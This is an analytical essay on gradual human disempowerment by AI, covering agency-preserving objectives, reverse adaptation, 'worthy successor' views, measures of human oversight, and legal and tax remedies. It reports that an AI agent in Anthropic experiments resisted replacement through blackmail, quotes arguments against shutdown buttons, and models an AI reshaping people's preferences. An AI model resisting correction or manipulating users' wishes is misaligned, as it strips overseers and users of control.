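| Corrupt council with human staff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI drafts, council debates and votes | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| AI decides, residents can change its goals | Mostly no | Only the goals | Yes | Yes |
| AI decides, goals fixed for good | No | No | At first | Yes, but with no effect |
| AI decides and shapes residents' wishes | No | No | Yes, by their new standards | Less and less |

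Many people would happily give up their work if they kept an income and some bargaining power. It is harder to agree on whether good results would make up for losing the power to make decisions and revise them.

### The case for handing over decisions

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson's critique, objects to treating every handover as a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI could be less so. Davidson compares keeping people in charge of such an AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges a handover by whether the resulting decisions are good for people or are what people would have wanted. A handover could even increase people's effective control, since a competent agent can get them more of what they want than they would get by acting badly on their own.

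Independent central banks give this some support. Many countries let them set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. But legislatures usually set the banks' goals and can change the laws that created them, so central banks are a precedent for the third row of the table, not the fourth.

AI might also protect people's purposes from being lost by accident. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that values now change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, could store complicated values without copying errors, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. A civilisation that relied on such systems for its important decisions might keep its values indefinitely. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had chosen the systems'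 goals.

A later generation might have good reasons to disagree with the group whose values a system preserves. In a 1959 national referendum, about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted rejected votes for women, but in 1971 about two-thirds accepted them. A system that perfectly preserved the majority's 1959 values would have permanently denied women the vote. The Swiss reversed the decision because the argument continued and they could vote again.

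Even if a really well-aligned AI would have foreseen the change and acted on what the voters would come to think, as a defender of the handover could argue, nobody in 1959 could have checked its forecast. A system that had misjudged the voters could have overruled them with equal confidence. People also work out what they think partly by arguing and by living with the results, so a forecast of where an argument will end isn't a full substitute for having it.

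The case for handing a decision to an automated system is strongest when people agree on the goal and can see whether the system achieves it, as with repairing water mains. It is much weaker when the decision is about which goals to have, or when a mistake would also leave people unable to discover it.

### Protecting agency as a separate goal

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI systems should protect people's ability to choose and pursue goals in future, as well as doing what people intend. It models an intent-aligned system as one that picks the action it expects a human evaluator to approve of most. Such a system can also gain approval by changing people's wishes into ones that are easier to meet, as a recommender trained for long-term engagement can. The evaluator may not notice, because people can feel in control when they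 aren't.

Their definition of agency starts with the goals open to a person that would promote their well-being, g₁ to gₖ. Each goal has a value f(g), which depends on how much it would help the person and on whether they could achieve it. The person's agency is the sum

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ).

To judge an action, the system adds up the values the goals would have afterwards. It multiplies the value of any goal that would be worse off by a penalty weight, ζ, so that a large gain in one goal cannot easily offset the loss of another. The system does this for everyone affected, adds the total to the approval it expects, and picks the action with the highest combined score. Mitelut and colleagues want the penalty to be large enough to outweigh any economic gain.

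The formula doesn't quite do this. Suppose a resident has two goals, learning to swim and starting a business, each worth 5. Replacing the pool with workshops would raise the value of the business goal to 12 and reduce that of the swimming goal to 0. The penalty weight multiplies the remaining value of the swimming goal, which is 0, so the plan scores 12 and beats the original 10. The rule therefore penalises partial losses but not complete ones. Subtracting a penalty for the value lost would fix this. With a penalty of twice the loss, the plan would score 12 − 10 = 2, below the original 10.

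Mitelut and colleagues also ran simple simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options that pay the same on average. In one, the options paid 1 every time, 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, or 100 once in a hundred. An AI that only watched and learned would have recommended these options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. Its estimates for the riskier options fluctuated more, so those options looked best or worst more often than they should have.

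In the next simulation, random outside influences changed how much the person valued each of the four options. After 10,000 choices, the person was still choosing all four at similar rates. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the option it expected to be most valuable, and each recommendation nudged up the value the person placed on that option. Each nudge was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but the person ended up choosing a single option almost exclusively. Basing the AI's advice on the person's original values slowed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could change any option's value preserved the variety, a result the researchers call trivial.

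The nudge has a larger effect than its size suggests because steady pushes add up, while random ones mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random pushes of one unit typically produce a net change of about 100 units, and ten thousand steady pushes of 1/200 of a unit produce 50. The researchers built the AI's influence into the simulation, so it shows what such influence could lead to but not how much influence real systems have. Experiments with feeds and chatbots are better evidence of that.

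The person in the simulation also earned much more from the one remaining option than from all four without the AI. Someone who cares only about results would call this a success. Mitelut and colleagues call it catastrophic, partly because they expect risky but potentially valuable options to disappear first. The simulation can't show which judgement is right, because it includes nothing that the person might later regret giving up.

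Protecting every option would also be expensive. A city can't keep a pool open forever in case someone wants to swim, and predicting how an action will affect everyone's future goals may be impossible. Mitelut and colleagues accept this and suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting checklist. The declaration wouldn't keep the pool open, but it protects the freedom of opinion and information that residents would need to argue for a new one.

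Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more and more of the evaluating, because people are poor judges of their own agency. This creates a further difficulty, since people would then rely on AI to judge whether they rely on it too much. Mitelut and colleagues ask who would have the right to decide that most people should give up their agency, and whether delegating nearly all of it could ever be safe, but they leave both questions open.

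### When people adjust their ends to the means

The pool's slow closure resembles what Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." Winner argued that large technical systems often reverse the order people expect, in which they decide what they want and then choose a tool. For example, a wish to get about becomes a wish for a car, and then a need for motorways.

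His example from schools shows how this differs from over-optimisation. Many American pupils spent much of their last school year practising for multiple-choice entrance exams marked by computer. If their writing got worse because the exams didn't measure it, that was over-optimisation, and anyone who still cared about writing could complain. But an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had also warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the exam didn't require it. If that happened, fewer people would see worse writing as something to complain about.

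Winner thought large organisations could bring about such changes deliberately. They gain control of their markets and influence their regulators. Once they achieve their purpose, they look for another, as NASA did after landing people on the moon. They also create the needs they serve, or announce a shortage that only their growth can relieve. Power companies did both in the 1970s, spending millions to advertise appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

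An obvious objection is that human needs have always depended on what was available, and nobody in 1500 needed a telephone. Winner agreed, and he didn't call the newer needs false, since people really felt them. He complained that businesses were stimulating needs far more deliberately than in any earlier period. He gave no measure of this, and he accepted that other cultures had been just as effective at suppressing needs for religious or practical reasons.

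His argument is more useful as another reason not to rely on surveys and approval ratings alone. In the imaginary city, an official who wanted to know whether the budget still served residents would learn more from a neighbouring city that had kept its pool than from another survey of those residents.

### When competition leaves no room for what people enjoy

Winner's organisations have managers who benefit from the change, but *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how valued activities could disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Art, humour, play, friendship and idle conversation all take time and resources. They may have helped our ancestors to survive or find partners, but they won't necessarily remain an advantage. If digital minds could copy themselves freely, those that did only profitable work would multiply faster than those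 that also spent time on these activities.

In another of his scenarios, digital minds replace more and more of their own mental functions with efficient standard modules, until nobody is conscious. Economic growth and technological progress could continue with no one there to enjoy them.

The argument assumes that these activities would no longer bring enough benefit to justify the resources they use. Jokes and music may help people judge a stranger's character, for example, but an employer who could inspect a digital worker's code would have less use for them. The argument also assumes that competition would be fierce enough to punish a small waste of resources. Assadi notes that many practices survive today even though they seem to be a competitive disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels.

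But Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Incomes are now far above subsistence, so people can spend some of their money on what they value. If economic growth eventually reaches a limit but the population keeps growing, perhaps through digital minds, incomes could fall back to subsistence. Technology has also changed too quickly for competition to settle on the most efficient institutions, but competition would have more time to do so if progress slowed. Both reasons concern the very long run.

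Bostrom proposed worldwide coordination to change which traits give a competitive advantage, so that minds with the capacities people value could compete. Assadi lists three ways to stop competition from deciding the future.

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that almost nobody wants.
- Separate powers could agree to restrain themselves, and keep the agreement.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals.

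Suppose competition is certain to decide the future if all three fail. Someone who gives each a 40% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones fail, should then accept at least a 22% chance (0.6³) that humanity won't choose its future. To get that below 1%, they would need to give each almost 80%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. The calculation shows only that dismissing the possibility requires being quite confident about something specific.

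Assadi also says that an unchosen future is not bad by definition. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined a similar world, in which digital workers compete at subsistence level. According to *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he tends to view it less negatively than Bostrom does.

### Successors with purposes of their own

Some people in the AI industry would accept a future that no longer served human purposes. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled Google's co-founder Larry Page arguing, at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the story from the *Wall Street Journal*. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs meetings on the subject, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor". He defines this, according to a 2025 news report reposted by the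 Center for Genetics and Society, as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place.

Davidson's well-aligned AI would serve human purposes, whereas a worthy successor would have its own. Supporters of the worthy successor idea see no loss in that if those purposes are better than ours. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button that could switch off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* also quotes his view that there is nothing sacred about human DNA.

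Most people would think it wrong to mistreat an intelligent being just because it belonged to another species, and parents generally hope their children will form purposes of their own. If a machine could love, discover things and be happy, it is hard to say why its life should count for less than a human's.

But parents don't give their children power over everyone else, and adults who do wrong still answer to courts. Parents also have some idea what they are bringing up, whereas nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. If our successors weren't conscious, Bostrom's empty economy would be a disaster even for someone who cared nothing about DNA. A commenter on *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* argues that people would have to be in control to correct a successor's bad values, because the successor might resist the correction. The commenter cites Anthropic's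 experiments on blackmail, in which an AI agent resisted being replaced even by a model that supposedly had the same goals.

Other critics object to who is making the decision. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people hold such beliefs but that those who do have great influence. At a "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York in September 2025, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. Another edition of the article, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), calls for a new humanism in response.

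The objection about consent is stronger for now because it doesn't depend on settling what machines are worth. Even a developer who is sure that a successor would be better than humanity has no authority to make that choice for everyone.

### Harmful drift and ordinary change

Earlier generations did not consent to how their societies changed either. No one chose the change from hunting to farming, and few medieval Europeans would have chosen a society in which most people rarely go to church. If values have always drifted, people who want to stop the drift now may simply be attached to the values they happen to have.

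So the lack of a choice can't be what makes drift harmful. Later approval isn't a reliable test of harm either, because the residents who no longer want a pool are as content as most Swiss voters are with the result of the 1971 referendum on women's suffrage. The cases differ in how the change happened. Swiss voters heard the arguments on both sides, could see women voting in neighbouring countries, and could have voted the other way. The residents never considered whether they wanted to become people who didn't swim.

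One test of a social change is whether people could see it happening, hear objections and try something else while it was under way, and whether they could still go back. Many ordinary changes do badly on this test. The adoption of farming fails nearly all of it, yet few people today would want to undo it. A change can fail the test and still turn out well, because the test measures the risk that people would not catch a change that was going badly.

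Davidson thinks ordinary culture would keep correcting such changes, because people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who used it well. This has probably worked for many harmful habits, though often slowly. But it works only if some people live differently and everyone can see the results. If one system, or many copies of it, advised almost everybody, there would be few people left to compare with. People could still compare their lives with the past, but they would probably learn about it from the same system.

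Speed also matters. When values change over several generations, grandparents who remember the older way can still defend it. A system that updated its advice every month could complete a similar change within a few years, before anyone had lived with the results for long. But the same system could also show residents what their city used to spend money on and what people had said in favour of it. Residents who read that record might still decide against a pool, but the decision would be theirs in a way the twenty-year closure was not.

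## How human influence could be measured and protected

Measuring human influence means asking what would have happened if people had chosen differently. The city's residents would not have learned from its published statistics whether closing the pool was really their decision. Incomes, employment and election turnout could all have risen during those twenty years even if it wasn't.

### What ordinary statistics miss

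Income figures show what people receive but not who decides it, so they would miss relative disempowerment. Employment figures can mislead too, because a law could keep clerks employed just to approve whatever a program recommended. Voter turnout can be high even when votes change nothing. The Soviet Union reported turnout above 99% in elections with one candidate for each seat.

These figures can also fall for harmless reasons, such as when people can afford to retire early. A better measure would show whether a different choice would have changed the result, whether people understood the options, and whether they could change course later. It would also have to specify whose influence it counts, because an average could stay level while control passed from millions of voters to a few shareholders.

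### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three areas they study. The table lists the main ones and the kind of data available for each.

| Area | Proposed indicator | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Official statistics, going back over a century in the United States |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and other capital | No standard category in national accounts |
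| Economy | Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and unsupervised AI spending | Surveys of the tools firms use, which don't count decisions |
| Culture | Share of popular content made by people | Rough estimates, since AI content often has no label |
| Culture | Close relationships between people and AI | Surveys, and companies' studies of their own chatbots |
| Culture | AI's ability to persuade | Experiments |
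| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Public texts that anyone can analyse |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | Incomplete official inventories |
| Politics | Whether elections and other democratic processes still change outcomes | Academic studies, but no standard series |

The available figures mostly show how far automation has spread. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said their firms had at least one automated management tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. The survey counts a firm with one scheduling program the same as a firm whose software chooses whom to dismiss.

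Data on job losses from automation will improve somewhat. From January 2027, California employers that carry out mass layoffs because of automation must report how many people are affected, their occupations and the tasks being automated. The state will publish summaries, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). These notices won't cover jobs that employers stop filling, which is how young workers might lose out first.

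An indicator that is easy to calculate can still be a poor proxy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of laws to see whether people can still understand them, but a short law that left every hard question to a program would score well. They also want to track how losses of human influence spread between areas, for instance through the use of AI in lobbying. Such data could eventually help researchers estimate r, the figure in the earlier calculation that determines whether losses die out or grow.

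### A single score for agency

Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency by a single number, H, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They don't explain how to calculate it, and they say it is not a calibrated scale. H also doesn't capture how influence is distributed or which decisions people can contest.

Their more useful idea is to separate H from a second quantity, Q, the probability that people will avoid a permanent loss of agency if some dangerous process is under way. A country under a temporary emergency government might have a low H and a high Q, because people have little say now but will probably get it back. A prosperous city might have a high H but a low Q if its council still votes on everything but no one can run its services without AI anymore. Tracking only H would not reveal the city's problem until it was too late to reverse.

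Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that several separate measures may be more informative than one score. A city that scored 0.9 for oversight and 0.1 for its ability to recover from a failure would average 0.5, the same as a city that scored 0.5 on both. But the first city would be in much more danger if its software failed.

### One indicator in full

A public agency could measure the share of its decisions that a person reviewed and could have changed.

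1. Choose which decisions to count. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a useful definition from state law, which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as access to housing, education, credit or health care. The agency should include decisions made without software, so that it can compare one year with another.
2. Count the decisions that a person looked at before they took effect.
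3. Of these, keep only the ones where the reviewer could see the underlying file, had time to read it and had the authority to change the result.
4. Test whether reviewers use that authority. An outside auditor adds wrong recommendations to the queue at random, and withdraws any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and its staff look at 80,000 of them. In 50,000 cases, the reviewer has the file, time and authority needed to correct a mistake. An auditor plants 400 errors among those cases, and the reviewers correct 120, or 30%. The agency could truthfully say that people review 80% of its decisions, but they would probably correct a mistake in only about 15% of them (30% of 50%). With 400 planted errors, the margin of error on the 15% figure is about two percentage points either way.

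Counting how often reviewers overrule the program would be simpler, but the result is hard to interpret. If the program is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer overrules it 2% of the time, and a reviewer who catches only 30% of its mistakes overrules it 0.6% of the time. An outsider who saw either figure couldn't tell whether the program was good or the reviewer was careless. Planted errors solve this problem, but the auditor must also check how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

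Agencies could game the indicator by giving reviewers plenty of time for simple cases and none for hard ones. Publishing the results for each type of decision would make this easier to spot. The indicator also leaves out people's influence over the rules. A town that voted on the goals of its benefits program but left individual cases to software would score zero. A second indicator could measure this influence by recording how long decisions take to change after a vote to change the rules.

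California's Department of Technology must already keep an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies, as CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) notes. That is part of what the state would need to measure human influence, but a list of systems doesn't show how many decisions each one makes or what the reviewers do.

### Better objectives and user control of feeds

Each remedy addresses a different part of the argument. Better objectives address the use of proxies. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that competition need not prevent their adoption, but Milli and colleagues found by re-ranking feeds that an objective that suits users better isn't necessarily better for public debate.

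Giving users control lets them choose the objective themselves. Control probably works best if they have it from the start, since switching off X's algorithm did not undo its apparent effect on people's views. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend monitoring how AI systems influence their users, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude.

### Requiring a person to decide

Some laws limit delegation to machines by requiring a human decision. The best known, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law allows.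 Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to step in and contest the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court (CJEU) made this harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*. A bank had rejected a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her credit score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it.

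Verfassungsblog (2023) describes two of the court's arguments. The first was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as the German court that referred the case had found. The second was that applicants would lose their right to meaningful information about how the score worked if it didn't count as a decision. The first argument depends on what happened to applications rather than on who formally approved them, which is close to how the indicator above works. But it has the same weakness as counting overrulings, because a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score blindly or may have checked each case and agreed.

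California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, applies to discipline and dismissal at work from July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use it if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

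PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a manager needs evidence beyond an AI system's output to fire an employee, but the law lets the manager take that evidence from the same data the system used. If a delivery company's records attach complaints about another driver to an employee, a manager who checks the employee's score against those complaints will confirm the mistake. The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says this will probably lead to lawsuits.

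The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $50 in staff time, an employer that considers only this penalty saves money by skipping reviews unless it expects to be caught more than one time in ten. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier. Once someone shows that a system played a part in a decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or didn't primarily rely on the system. The law doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't help the applicants in the invented city whom the software ranked low. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring.

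These laws protect people only if reviewers are willing and able to disagree with the machine. The silent approvals at the software company that He and colleagues studied are a reason for concern, but neither that study nor the court's finding about low credit scores shows how many mistakes reviewers catch. A legal requirement to test reviewers with planted errors would provide that evidence and make it harder for employers to treat review as a formality.

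### Taxing AI use and spreading ownership

A token tax is meant to address the loss of wages and tax revenue. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies charge for. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing them through a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

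They use a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε describes how strongly the tax base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% to 18% of GDP as capital's share rises from 40% to 80%.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. A chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore seem to owe nothing, so the tax would do more to replace lost government revenue than to keep accountants in work.

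To enforce the tax, the cloud companies that run the models would carry out up to three checks.

1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own records, without access to the inside of the model.
2. If that doesn't work, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method for taxing oil.
3. If that fails too, the AI company must show auditors how the model produces its tokens.

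Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to do the first two checks reliably, so for now only the third and most intrusive would work. An AI company can often divide the same text into tokens in several ways and report the smallest number. It can use reasoning tokens that auditors don't see, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. The cloud company may also belong to the AI company it is supposed to check. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers has no cloud company to report on it, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips.

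A tax on computation would be easier to audit than a tax on tokens, but Irwin and colleagues prefer the token tax because a computation tax would halve if a model needed half as much computation for the same work. Their token tax would be a percentage of the price, though, so it would also halve if the saving halved the price. Countries that imposed such a tax might also face retaliation, as when the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

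Wider ownership would give people a claim on profits instead. They could hold shares directly or through a public wealth fund, which Irwin and colleagues mention as a possible complement to the tax. Ownership doesn't require counting tokens, and it would include profits from sales between businesses. But it protects people's influence only if they can vote on or sell their holdings and the managers act in their interests.

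### Limits on delegation

Some decisions could stay with people even when software makes them well. According to PYMNTS, a new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend separating advice from action, so that a system can, for instance, read records but not change them. They also want stronger checks on decisions with more serious consequences, and checks that don't all fail for the same reason. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but may miss the full 10% if both rely on the same AI summary.

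Limits on automation matter most in the army, police, courts and election offices, where losing human staff would make other losses harder to reverse. These services could also keep people who know how to do the work, and run without AI for a few days each year to check that staff can still do it. This would cost more than a brief pause in AI training because it would have to continue indefinitely.

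The main weakness of restrictions on AI is the value they give up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction gives up, the more reason companies have to evade it. Countries that accept the loss may also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect restrictions to be mostly stopgaps while people look for lasting ways to strengthen their influence.

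### When a remedy shifts the burden

State support for people who have lost their wages makes them more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this problem "shifting the burden", and each remedy has some version of it.

| Remedy | Whom people would depend on more | What could reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Better objectives for feeds | The platform or regulator that sets them | A choice of rankings from different providers |
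| Required human decisions | Reviewers and whoever pays them | Outside tests, and appeals to an independent body |
| Taxes on AI use | The government that distributes the money | Payments that a government can't easily stop, and other sources of income |
| Wider ownership | Fund managers, and courts that enforce property rights | Several competing funds, and owners' power to dismiss managers |
| Limits on delegation | The officials and professionals who keep the power to decide | Divided authority, and regular elections or rotation |

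The objection is strongest against the tax, which could help create the AI-funded rentier states that Irwin and colleagues themselves warn about. Taxing consumption partly answers this, because the government would earn more when its citizens had money to spend. But that no longer works if the government gives them the money. If it pays someone $100 and they spend $20 of it on AI, a 10% tax returns only $2.

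Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and its experience shows that such payments can be vulnerable even in a democracy. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, and most of them had other income. People without wages would need stronger protection, such as a constitutional right to the payment or shares in their own names.

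These safeguards depend on the state too, since it writes constitutions and enforces property rights. Personal AI advisers might help people follow what their government was doing, but people would then depend on whoever supplied the advisers.

The objection doesn't rule out remedies that make people more dependent on an institution, provided they can still withdraw their support from it. For example, dependence on government payments is reasonably defensible if voters can replace the government, appeal to independent judges and live for a while without the payments.
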